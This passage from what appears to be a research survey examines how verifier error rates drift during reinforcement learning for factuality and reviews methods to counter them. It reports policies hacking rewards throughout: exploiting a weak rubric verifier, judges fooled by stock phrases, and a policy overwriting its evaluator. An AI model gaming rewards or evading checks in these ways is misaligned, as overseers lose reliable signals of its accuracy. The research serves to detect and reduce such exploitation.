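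Verifier errors are therefore plausibly scattered when they come from isolated mistakes on the web, but probably not when they come from shared beliefs, writing habits or flaws in the verdict model. The rubric experiment supports this distinction, because its policy exploited a weak verifier across many medical and science questions.

The lack of direct evidence of exploits in factuality training is only mildly reassuring. The reward barely rose in Amatya and colleagues' shortened FactGRPO run, so the policy had little chance to learn any exploit. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which could end a run before an exploit had spread. The reward can't reveal an exploit either, because Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier accepts two sets of responses equally, the training record is identical whether or not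 one of them is wrong. To find an exploit, researchers would have to check accepted claims from before and after training, group the false ones by cause, and see whether any cause had become more common.

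## How verifier error rates change as the policy trains

Researchers usually measure a verifier's α and β once, on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes what the policy writes. Those measurements can go out of date if the policy moves to types of claims on which the verifier errs more or less often, or if the remaining false claims become harder to detect. Both changes count as verifier drift. A rise in the share of true claims does not, because it does not by itself change α or β, but auditors can easily confuse all three.

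### More true claims, same error rates

Suppose that throughout training the verifier accepts 5% of false claims (α = 0.05) and rejects 20% of true ones (β = 0.20). When 40% of the policy's claims are true, the verifier rejects 80 of the 400 true claims in every 1,000 and 570 of the 600 false ones, so 12% of its rejections are wrong. When 90% are true, it rejects 180 of the 900 true claims and 95 of the 100 false ones, so 65% of its rejections are wrong.

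| Claims that are true | Rejections that are wrong | Acceptances that are wrong | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 8.6% | 89.0% |
| 60% | 24% | 4.0% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 46% | 1.5% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 65% | 0.7% | 81.5% |

If an audit reported only the last column, or only the share of rejections that annotators confirmed, the verifier would seem to have got worse. Similarly, at the rates estimated earlier for VeriScore on biographies (α = 0.03, β = 0.32), about 35% of its rejections were wrong when 62% of claims were true, and 75% would be wrong if 90% were true.

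Youden's J stays at 0.75 in this example, so the expected advantage of a more accurate response shrinks by the same factor early and late in training. But the true differences between responses get smaller as the policy improves, while the noise from wrong verdicts does not. If each claim is independently true with probability p, the share of the variation in reward that reflects real differences in accuracy is:

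J²p(1 − p) / [a(1 − a)], where a = α + Jp

The share of variation within a group that reflects real differences in accuracy, rather than verifier errors, is 59% when 40% of claims are true and 25% when 90% are. Late in training, when most claims are true, most of the variation therefore comes from verifier errors.

The incentives also change. Suppose the reward is the share of supported claims, and some true facts are so well documented that the verifier always accepts them.

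| Change in the response | Gain in expected reward when 40% of claims are true | Gain when 90% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every false claim | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| Replace every true claim with a well-documented one | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Early in training, the policy gains much more from being accurate than from choosing facts that are easy to verify, but later this can reverse. No one has measured this reversal in factuality training, but it follows from the arithmetic whenever β is well above zero and differs between facts.

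### A move to other types of claims

This switch also changes the average β. The verifier in an earlier example rejects 5% of true claims about an architect's famous buildings and 60% of true claims about village projects. If half of the policy's true claims are of each type, β is 0.33. If training raises the share about famous buildings to 90%, β falls to 0.11. It falls because the biographies now omit most of the village projects, not because the verifier has become better at judging either type.

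Average α can move in the opposite direction. Suppose the verifier accepts 2% of invented details but 40% of misconceptions that it shares with the policy. Training removes most of the inventions, because the verifier nearly always rejects them, and few of the misconceptions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented details | 300 | 30 |
| Shared misconceptions | 80 | 72 |
| False claims accepted | 38 | 29 |
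| α | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Here α nearly triples even though the verifier accepts fewer false claims in total. A rising α therefore doesn't prove that the policy has learned to exploit the verifier, because α also rises when training removes the easily detected errors.

The best hint of such a move in factuality training is the rise in Wikipedia-supported claims after FactGRPO. New types of output can also appear before reinforcement learning begins. Amatya and colleagues tested their FactGRPO model on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The original model attempted 19% of the questions and got 18% of those right. After the supervised stage alone, the model attempted 58% and got 9% right, and reinforcement learning barely changed either figure. An audit of the original model would therefore have been out of date before reinforcement learning started.

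### When errors become harder to detect

Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose α rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers became stronger (its true-negative rate, 1 − α, fell from 0.68 to 0.17). They add that nobody has measured this effect directly in reinforcement learning, and the original experiment did not involve training.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, then judge all 15 models' answers without a reference answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. J can't be higher than 1 − α, so Qwen2.5-72B's J was at most 0.68 on the weaker model's solutions and 0.17 on the stronger model's.

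The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Zhou and colleagues also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often verifiers rejected wrong answers to it, so harder problems probably don't explain the increase in α. They suggest that weaker models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. When another language model labeled the solutions, it marked fewer surface errors in those from stronger models, which supports this explanation.

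GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank when strong models wrote the answers, because both verifiers accepted more of the wrong answers.

β did rise with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi quote the study's rates as 0.49 on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.006 on the easiest. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the false refutes on hard problems. A policy that moves on to harder material could therefore face a higher β.

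Zhang reports a similar contrast in code. Language models were good at recognising wrongly accepted programs from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, but only modestly better than chance with programs from two frontier models. Zhang does not present this as a general law.

These results carry over only partly to claim verifiers. An atomic claim contains no chain of reasoning, so "She published a memoir in 2011" looks the same whether a weak or a strong model wrote it. If the year is wrong, a verifier can detect the error by comparing the claim with a page that gives the right year, without any other sign of error. The risk is greater for a verifier that reads whole responses or falls back on memory. The pattern also held for Zhou and colleagues' knowledge questions, where the judges had no sources to consult.

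### A rubric verifier measured during training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, provides the closest measurement from reinforcement learning. The reward in that study is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the verifier marks as met, so it adds up many small verdicts, as a factuality reward does.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each set, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong verifier. Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were false supports and 6.8% were false refutes. If responses met about 30% of the criteria, roughly the share found for the untrained model in another part of the study, then α (the share of unmet criteria marked as supported)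 was about 0.15 and β (the share of met criteria marked as refuted) was about 0.23.

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses as the training verifier but did not influence training. Every 25 steps, the researchers used 300 test prompts to find criteria that the training verifier marked as met at that checkpoint but not at the previous one. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

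| Training verifier | Domain | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

These percentages are shares of the verifier's credits, not values of α, so they could rise even if α stayed constant. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are wrong early in training. If the policy later earns 39 wrong credits again but only 21 correct ones instead of 61, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65%.

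Other results suggest that α rose too. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. If the true share of criteria met is constant, the verifier can only give more credit by accepting more unmet criteria or rejecting fewer met ones. The growing share of wrong new credits suggests that it accepted more unmet criteria. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 at step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished with a score of 0.316.

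The policy does not seem to have discovered a new kind of flaw. The researchers had language models sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion had several parts, and the verifier accepted a response that met only some of them.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The verifier inferred something that the response did not contain.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The verifier accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic.

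The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions barely changed between verifiers, between domains or during training. Claim verifiers also make the first kind of error when they check unsplit claims.

The researchers also repeated the weak-verifier medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the trend was not limited to a small policy. However, they trained each configuration only once.

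The reference panel also makes mistakes. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each domain, and the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 in macro-F1 (out of 100) against those labels. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the credits counted as its errors may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports calling it the weaker verifier.

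Even the strong verifier did not prevent a decline in factual accuracy. In its medical run, the three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts and rated the trained policy's factual correctness 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, and little penalised false statements. This is a flaw in the reward, separate from any change in α.

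The researchers also looked for a warning sign that didn't require the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in panel reward, whereas the training reward with the weak verifier kept rising until around the final checkpoint. The method doesn't transfer directly to factuality training, which has no rubric to put in the prompt.

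In factuality training, the policy chooses which claims it makes, whereas a rubric fixes the criteria for each prompt. Changes in the types of claims may therefore affect claim verifiers more than rubric-based graders.

### Do errors always grow?

Several other verifiers became less reliable during training. *D2PO* (2024) measured how often a fixed reward model preferred the better of two responses from the current policy. Its accuracy generally fell as training went on, at times to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. In a run that Gupta and Joshi describe, which used the majority answer as the reference, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In the arithmetic runs with planted errors, α approached 1.

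In *PROBE* (2026), researchers trained a model to expose rule-breaking by AI agents, with a language-model judge supplying part of the reward. For one rule, which requires confirmation before an agent changes data, the number of violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 across GRPO checkpoints. A rule-based check confirmed none of them. In a separate sample of 207 cases covering four rules, the judge made 121 false accusations and missed 4 violations. If a false accusation counts as a false support, α was about 0.73. That sample pools different rules, so it doesn't show whether α changed during training.

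*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) uses reward from an answer key as a control for reward from a language-model judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy over 150 steps with the answer key, but showed no clear gain with a language-model judge. At step 57, the stronger judge accepted a fluent answer that gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

A verifier's reliability doesn't always decline as the policy trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses that Qwen3-1.7B wrote over 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. But the run was short, and in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left little signal to learn from. The average could also have stayed steady because changes in α and β cancelled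 out. Zhang's weak software tests likewise showed no clear growth in wrongly accepted programs.

None of these experiments involved a claim verifier, so they show that drift can happen but not how much to expect in factuality training.

### The missing measurement in factuality training

We found no study that labels a claim verifier's errors before and after factuality training. Amatya and colleagues came closest, but their audit pooled the claims from all six models.

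Separate figures for each model would still be imprecise, because an average of only about 14 rejected claims per model had an agreed label. If the annotators confirmed 9 of 14, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 39% to 84%.

Other factuality studies lack the necessary labels. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation because of the cost, about $4 per response by a 2023 estimate. Li and colleagues tested their checklist verifier on separate English and Chinese test sets, but a fixed test set can't show how the verifier handles a policy's outputs as they change during training.

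### How to measure drift

A study could separate the three changes as follows:

1. **Fix the prompts.** Choose prompts that the policy never trains on, covering both famous and obscure subjects, and use the same sampling settings throughout.
2. **Save several checkpoints.** Start with the model that enters reinforcement learning. Two checkpoints may not be enough, because behaviour can change abruptly. In one of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs, the refusal rate jumped from 34% in the third fifth of training to 93% in the fourth.
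3. **Run the verifier on all checkpoints together.** Use the same verdict model and the same stored copy of the web. Otherwise, new pages or a model update could look like an effect of training.
4. **Label the claims blind.** Hide both the verdict and the checkpoint from at least two annotators, and let them search for evidence themselves. Claims they can't settle should stay separate, with α and β calculated both ways.
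5. **Report α and β by type of claim, with intervals.** Types could include dates, nationalities, links between facts and general statements, divided further by how well documented the subject is. The intervals should allow for similar errors within the same response.

The results would then show how much of a change in α came from each source. Let wₖ be the share of false claims that belong to type k, and αₖ the verifier's error rate on that type. Between two checkpoints:

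Δα = Σₖ Δwₖ ᾱₖ + Σₖ w̄ₖ Δαₖ

Bars denote averages over the two checkpoints. The first sum measures the effect of claims shifting between types, and the second measures the effect of changes in detectability within each type. In the earlier example with inventions and misconceptions, the first sum accounts for the entire rise of 0.19. The same formula works for β, using shares of true claims. The split depends on how finely the types are defined, since a broad type can hide shifts between its subtypes.

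The study should also include a fixed set of known false claims at every checkpoint, because a better policy produces fewer errors on which to test the verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how an audit can go wrong without them. They tested a checker for the format of mathematics answers by how well its score predicted whether the whole answer was acceptable. Success required the right format and the right answer, so the area under the ROC curve was:

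AUC = (1 − q)A_own + qA_cross

Here q is the share of failed answers that already had the right format. A_own measures how well the checker separates successes from badly formatted answers, and A_cross measures how well it separates successes from well-formatted wrong answers. As the policy learned the format, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 and the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though the checker still separated successes from badly formatted answers almost perfectly (A_own = 0.995). A claim verifier could appear to fail in the same way if researchers compared it with ratings of whole answers and most of the remaining complaints were about relevance.

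Measuring changes in α, the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, takes a large sample because false claims become scarce as the policy trains. Detecting a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 with 80% power takes about 430 false claims per checkpoint. If 90% of claims are true, researchers would need to label about 4,300 claims to find that many. Labeling mainly rejected claims would save little work, because α also depends on the few false claims among the many that the verifier accepts.

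At 28 claims per biography, 4,300 claims come from about 154 responses. Labelling them at $4 per response would cost roughly $600 per checkpoint. Using two annotators, open web searches and more responses to allow for correlated errors would raise the cost several times, but probably still be affordable for a study of a few checkpoints.

Training a second policy with a different verifier would help explain any rise in α. Researchers could run the original verifier on both policies' outputs and compare α at similar levels of accuracy. If α rose only for the policy trained with the original verifier, exploitation would be the likely cause. If it rose equally for both, it would be more likely that the errors that remain as policies improve are harder to detect.

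## Methods for reducing the effect of verifier errors

Methods for reducing the effect of verifier errors tend to address only one kind of error. A correction for random errors doesn't fix a misconception that the policy and the verifier share, and a better verdict model can't supply a missing web page. Most tests of these methods use mathematics and small artificial tasks.

### Correcting for known error rates

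Under random errors, the verifier's reward r̃ for a response averages α + Jr, where r is the correct reward. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues solves this for r:

r̂ = (r̃ − α) / (1 − α − β)

The average of r̃ is α + Jr. Substituting this average for r̃ in the correction gives r, so the corrected reward is right on average, though not for any single response. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17.

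The formula also works when the reward is the share of claims the verifier marks as supported, which averages α + Jp for a true precision of p. But dividing by J magnifies the noise from wrong verdicts. At the VeriScore error rates for biographies (α = 0.03, β = 0.32), this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the score of a 28-claim biography, and the correction raises it to 0.11.

The forward correction needs only β. It multiplies the gradient of every accepted response by β and that of every rejected response by β − 1. The average multipliers are:

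- for a right response, (1 − β)β + β(β − 1) = 0
- for a wrong response, αβ + (1 − α)(β − 1) = −J

Right responses therefore have no direct effect on average, while wrong ones become less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, right responses become more likely by the same total amount. The expected update is J times the correct one, and no division by J is needed.

GRPO's group normalisation would cancel both corrections. The backward correction shifts and scales the verifier's reward, and the forward multiplier is the reward minus (1 − β). Subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling, which leaves the uncorrected advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the standard deviation. They subtract the average reward of the other responses in the group for the backward correction,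 and subtract nothing for the forward correction.

In one of their mathematics experiments, α was 0.2, and β was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 20.3% before training. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered it to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%.

These gains are large, but they may not come from knowing the error rates. Random errors leave the expected update pointing in the right direction, so in theory a correction mainly changes its size. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's usual normalisation, which could have helped on its own. In a separate test with a true β of 0.2, the forward correction worked about equally well when given any value from 0.1 to 0.3, and the backward correction stayed strong when given rates that were too low. Both results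 suggest that the exact rates matter little. Training without normalisation or a correction would help show how much of the gain comes from dropping normalisation.

### Why the corrections miss shared mistakes

Both corrections treat all accepted responses alike, so they can't change which response scores higher. In the earlier example, biographies that called Marta Ilves Estonian earned 1.0 and those that correctly called her Finnish earned 0.8. With the VeriScore rates, the backward correction changes these rewards to 1.49 and 1.18, so the incorrect biographies still score higher. This explains why, in the mathematics result, a correction given the true error rates did not help when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes.

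A correction could do more if it used separate error rates for each type of claim. The earlier verifier rejects 5% of true claims about famous buildings and 60% of those about village projects (α = 0.03 for both), so a supported claim would count as 1.05 for a famous building and 2.62 for a village project. On average, true claims of both types would earn 1 and false ones 0, so the policy would no longer gain by leaving out claims about village projects.

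However, this would strongly reward false claims about villages if the verifier accepted more of them than the audit suggested. If the true α were 0.10, a false claim about a village would receive an average reward of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a false claim about a famous building. Type-specific corrections therefore need repeated audits, and they seem to be untested in factuality training.

### What the training record can't reveal

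Suppose the verifier accepts both "Ilves is Finnish" and "Ilves is Estonian", and only one is true. Whichever it is, if the policy's starting parameters, the verifier's verdicts and the random choices are the same, every answer, reward and update will be the same too. So no one can tell from the training record whether she is Finnish or Estonian.

Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove three limits. First, a monitor that reads only the record raises the alarm equally often whether or not the verifier is accepting wrong responses. Second, knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help to identify them, because for any accepted response there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time. Third, no method that relies on the record alone is guaranteed to make wrongly accepted responses rarer without also making correct ones rarer, since an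 update against "Estonian", for example, helps in one possible world but does harm in the other.

These proofs rule out only guarantees. A lucky guess could still be right, and someone who knows where Ilves was born can spot the error immediately. The record can also help in choosing what to check, such as a phrase that has suddenly become common, but deciding whether the claims are false requires information from outside it.

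### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues get that information from audits, which give the true label of some accepted responses. Let h be the probability that a response is wrong but accepted, and g the gradient of the total probability of acceptance. The method has four steps:

1. Audit a random sample of the accepted responses.
2. Use the wrong ones to estimate ∇h, the direction in which wrongly accepted responses become more likely fastest. Each one's contribution is divided by its chance of being audited, so that it also stands for those nobody checked.
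3. Remove the part of this direction that lies along g.
4. Add a step in the opposite direction to the normal update.

The added step is:

u = −λ[∇h − (∇h · g / ‖g‖²) g]

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Step 3 matters because all responses share the same parameters, so pushing directly against wrong answers can also suppress correct ones. In a small simulation, leaving out step 3 at first made both rarer. With step 3, the correction is at right angles to g and, to first order, doesn't change the total probability of acceptance. If the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability taken from wrongly accepted responses must then go to correct ones.

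In the digit-replacement experiment, the policy ended with 2.2% correct answers under ordinary GRPO. With the audit correction, the policy reached 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

This was an easy case for auditing because the labels were exact and the prompts offered one obvious shortcut, copying the hint. A few audited errors were therefore probably enough to find the right direction for most of the rest. False claims in biographies, by contrast, have many causes. Claim verifiers also reject many true claims, which breaks the assumption behind step 3. A correction that holds acceptance steady could replace false claims with whatever the verifier accepts most easily, such as general statements about architecture.

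### What it costs to audit accepted claims

Consider the earlier example of a training run with 32,000 groups of four biographies, spread over 500 steps. At 28 claims per biography, about 12 of them accepted, the verifier accepts roughly 1.5 million claims. The 2023 estimate of $4 per response works out at about 14 cents per claim. If 3% of accepted claims are false, as in the VeriScore audit, the costs are:

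| Share of accepted claims audited | Claims labelled | Cost | False claims found | False claims found per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,400 | $2,200 | 460 | 1 |
| 10% | 154,000 | $22,000 | 4,600 | 9 |
| 25% | 384,000 | $55,000 | 11,500 | 23 |

Auditing 1% of claims is feasible, but it finds only one false claim per training step, which is too few to correct that step reliably. Because only one claim in 100 is audited, each false claim found would have to count as 100. Subtracting 100 claims from the score of a 28-claim biography would lower it by about 3.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

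A 1% audit is probably more useful for finding recurring errors. If one writing habit caused a tenth of the false supports, the audit would find about 46 examples over the whole run. Researchers could then repair the verifier or audit that kind of claim more often. The cost would be several times higher with two annotators and open web searches. Training would also have to wait for the labels or use labels from earlier steps.

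### Checking rejected claims again

False refutes are cheaper to find, because they are all among the rejected claims. A second verifier can recheck those claims with a new search query or another source. If it accepts a share t of the true claims it receives and a share f of the false ones, J changes by:

ΔJ = βt − (1 − α)f

At the VeriScore error rates, a second check of rejected claims improves J only if f, the share of false claims it accepts, is less than about a third of t, the share of true claims it accepts. For example, if it accepts 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, β falls from 0.32 to 0.13, α rises from 0.03 to 0.13, and J rises from 0.65 to 0.74. This requires 565 extra checks for every 1,000 claims.

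The second check could do more harm than good even if it raises J, because it replaces false refutes, which the policy can mostly just avoid, with false supports, which it may learn to exploit.

Cai and colleagues tried such appeals in mathematics. A rule-based checker judged every answer, and a small language model called TinyV rechecked a random 10% of the rejected ones. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

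| Policy | Rules only | Language-model judge only | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four policies. One likely reason is that the second verifier accepted wrong answers. On 500 test problems, a language-model verifier accepted 168 wrong answers, while the rules accepted none. Also, because only a tenth of the rejections are rechecked, two equally good answers in a group can get different rewards. Adding the forward correction, with β estimated from the appeals, gave the best average for every policy. The run with a reported call count needed only about 8,000 calls to TinyV.

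Gupta and Joshi describe a more favourable result from mathematics, in which correcting false refutes raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. For a claim verifier, a second check would probably help most if it looked for new evidence.

### Stronger verifiers and panels

A stronger verdict model makes fewer mistakes with the same evidence. Gupta and Joshi summarise a code experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The rubric experiments described earlier supported the same conclusion.

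Large verifiers can still be fooled, though. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols or stock phrases about reasoning led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time and OpenAI's o1 to accept them 6% of the time. In other tests, verifiers that write out their judgement were fooled by simple patterns in up to 78% of cases, while verifiers that only output a score stayed robust. Claim extraction should remove most such phrases before they reach the verdict model, but a verifier that reads the whole response lacks this protection.

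Researchers can also take the majority verdict of several verdict models. The benefit depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate. The values in the table are for three hypothetical verifiers that are each wrong on 10% of claims, and come from the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

| Error correlation | Where a correlation of this size was measured | Error rate of the majority |
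|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.8% |
| 0.07 | Between a frontier and an open model | 4.2% |
| 0.39 | Among nine models from seven families | 8.1% |
| 0.56 | Among three frontier models | 9.1% |

A panel of three frontier models would cost about three times as much as one model and remove less than a tenth of its errors. Weaker models that are less similar to each other could remove more, as long as their error rates are not much higher. If every member received the same search results, they would all lack any evidence the search missed, so a panel whose members search separately might remove more errors than one that only mixes model families.

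### Retraining the verifier during training

If α rises because the policy has moved to new kinds of claims, researchers could retrain the verifier on them. They would sample claims from the current policy, get audit labels, add them to the older training examples, and test the new verifier on both old and new claims before using it. Without the older examples, the verifier might start accepting errors that it had learned to catch. Several rounds would be affordable at the earlier estimate of $600 for about 4,300 labels.

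A verifier retrained on labels from a language model could learn that model's misconceptions. No one seems to have directly tested a claim verifier retrained this way. The closest evidence comes from a method that retrains a different model, the one that chooses which claims to check.

### A critic that picks the claim to check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second language model, the critic, alongside the policy. Each round works as follows:

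1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads a biography and proposes a claim that is likely to be false.
3. FActScore checks whether the claim appears in the biography and is correct according to Wikipedia.
4. If the claim fails, the critic is rewarded and the biography counts as bad. If it passes, the biography counts as good.
5. Both models learn from their good and bad outputs through DPO, a method that makes preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones.

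If the critic is perfect, a biography passes only if it has no false claims, so this reward is all-or-nothing and avoids checking every claim. Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on biographies of 50 others. The table gives their results for eight-sentence biographies. FactTune-FS checks every claim, and ArmoRM is a reward model that scores the whole text without looking anything up.

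| Policy and method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Verification calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
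| Qwen3-8B, FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than checking every claim and used about a sixth or a seventh of the verification calls. This count excludes the compute used to run and train the critic. On four-sentence biographies, the larger policy scored 0.796 with RLAC and 0.786 with FactTune-FS.

Two further runs with the smaller policy each changed one part. Replacing FActScore's verdicts with random labels lowered the score to 0.607, just below the untrained policy, which fits the prediction that nothing is learned when J is zero. Freezing the critic gave a score of 0.825, but the biographies had only 17.8 correct facts, fewer than before training. The policy soon passed about 81% of the frozen critic's checks, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's, because it learned to avoid what the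 frozen critic looked for. In a similar test with code, the share of test cases that exposed real bugs fell from 42% to 34% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a critic that kept learning.

These results support retraining a checker as the policy changes, but RLAC doesn't correct FActScore's errors and may magnify some of them. The critic earns its reward whenever FActScore rejects a claim, whether or not the claim is false. Suppose FActScore accepts a biography's false claim that Ilves is Estonian but rejects its true claim about her memoir. The critic then learns to flag the memoir and ignore the nationality.

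A critic that chooses which claim to check could greatly increase the effect of verifier errors. If a biography has twenty true claims and the verifier wrongly rejects each with independent probability β = 0.1, checking one at random would fail the biography 10% of the time. A critic that found a wrongly rejected claim whenever one existed would fail it 88% of the time. We can't tell from Wu and colleagues' results whether this happened, because they used FActScore for both the training verdicts and the final scores. Human labels for the claims the critic chose would settle the question.

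### KL penalties

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which could slow the spread of an exploit. But it doesn't distinguish correct responses from wrongly accepted ones. In the earlier formula for the best policy, both become more likely by the same factor, so the share of accepted responses that are wrong is the same as in the starting model.

In the earlier example, which began with 10% "Finnish" and 30% "Estonian", training without a penalty ended at 7% "Finnish" and 90% "Estonian". With a penalty weight κ of 0.25, the best policy gives 24% "Finnish" and 73% "Estonian". The penalty keeps the correct answer, "Finnish", from disappearing, but three quarters of the accepted answers are still wrong.

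Moya and colleagues also derive a bound from the penalty. If training starts from the reference model with an acceptance probability of p, the KL divergence K can't exceed (1 − p)/κ, and the probability of a wrongly accepted response can't change by more than √(K/2). This bound is too weak for normal settings. With a p of 0.4 and a κ of 0.001, it limits the change to 17, but a probability can never change by more than 1. Limiting the change to 0.1 would take a κ of 30, and the policy would then barely learn.

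A policy's distance from its starting model is not a reliable warning sign. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the policy trained with RLAC moved steadily away from the starting model as its FActScore rose from 0.653 to 0.889. The policy trained with ArmoRM also moved away, but without a comparable gain in factuality.

### Early stopping

Stopping training early helps when a policy improves at first and later exploits the verifier. In the rubric experiment with the weak medical verifier, stopping at step 200 would have kept the best version of the policy.

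The right time to intervene varies widely. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, the reward diverged from true performance at around step 250 with a logic checker and around step 450 with a fine-tuned judge. With another judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. In one experiment, the policy could overwrite its evaluator. The exploit at first failed and became rarer, so a researcher who checked then might have thought the danger was over, but it later returned and became dominant.

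The training record can't show which false claims the verifier accepted, so choosing when to stop requires trusted labels at each checkpoint. If answers to the same prompt typically differ in true precision by about 0.10, labelling 150 biographies at each of two checkpoints could detect a change of roughly two or three percentage points and would cost about $600 per checkpoint. Stopping early is the wrong response to random errors, and it can't help a policy that starts to exploit the verifier before learning anything useful.

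### Methods by type of error

The last column covers training a policy for factuality, not just scoring finished text. Restricting the sources, removing duplicate claims, and Binary RAR are methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Error it addresses | Main evidence | Tested in factuality training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward and forward corrections | Random errors | Gains in mathematics, possibly helped by dropping normalisation | No test found |
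| Audit correction | Exploitable false supports | Large gains on a digit task | No test found |
| Second check of rejected claims | False refutes | Mixed results in mathematics | No test found |
| Stronger verdict model | Misread evidence | Gains in code and with rubrics | No controlled test found |
| Panel of verifiers | Verdict errors that the members don't share | Error correlations on fixed outputs | No test found |
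| Retraining the verifier | Verifier drift | Indirect, from RLAC's critic | Only for the critic |
| RLAC | A policy learning to evade a fixed critic | Higher FActScore with fewer checks | Yes, but with the same checker for reward and evaluation |
| Binary RAR | False refutes from missing evidence | Fewer wrong claims in one study, little difference from VeriScore in another | Yes |
| Source allowlist | Misconceptions repeated on the web | Used to build a benchmark | No test found |
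| Removing duplicate claims | Repeated credit for one fact | Tested on finished text | No test found |
| KL penalty | Spread of exploitable errors | Theory | Used, but its effect on verifier errors is unmeasured |
| Early stopping | Exploits that appear late | Rubric and mathematics runs | Used, but its effect on verifier errors is unmeasured |
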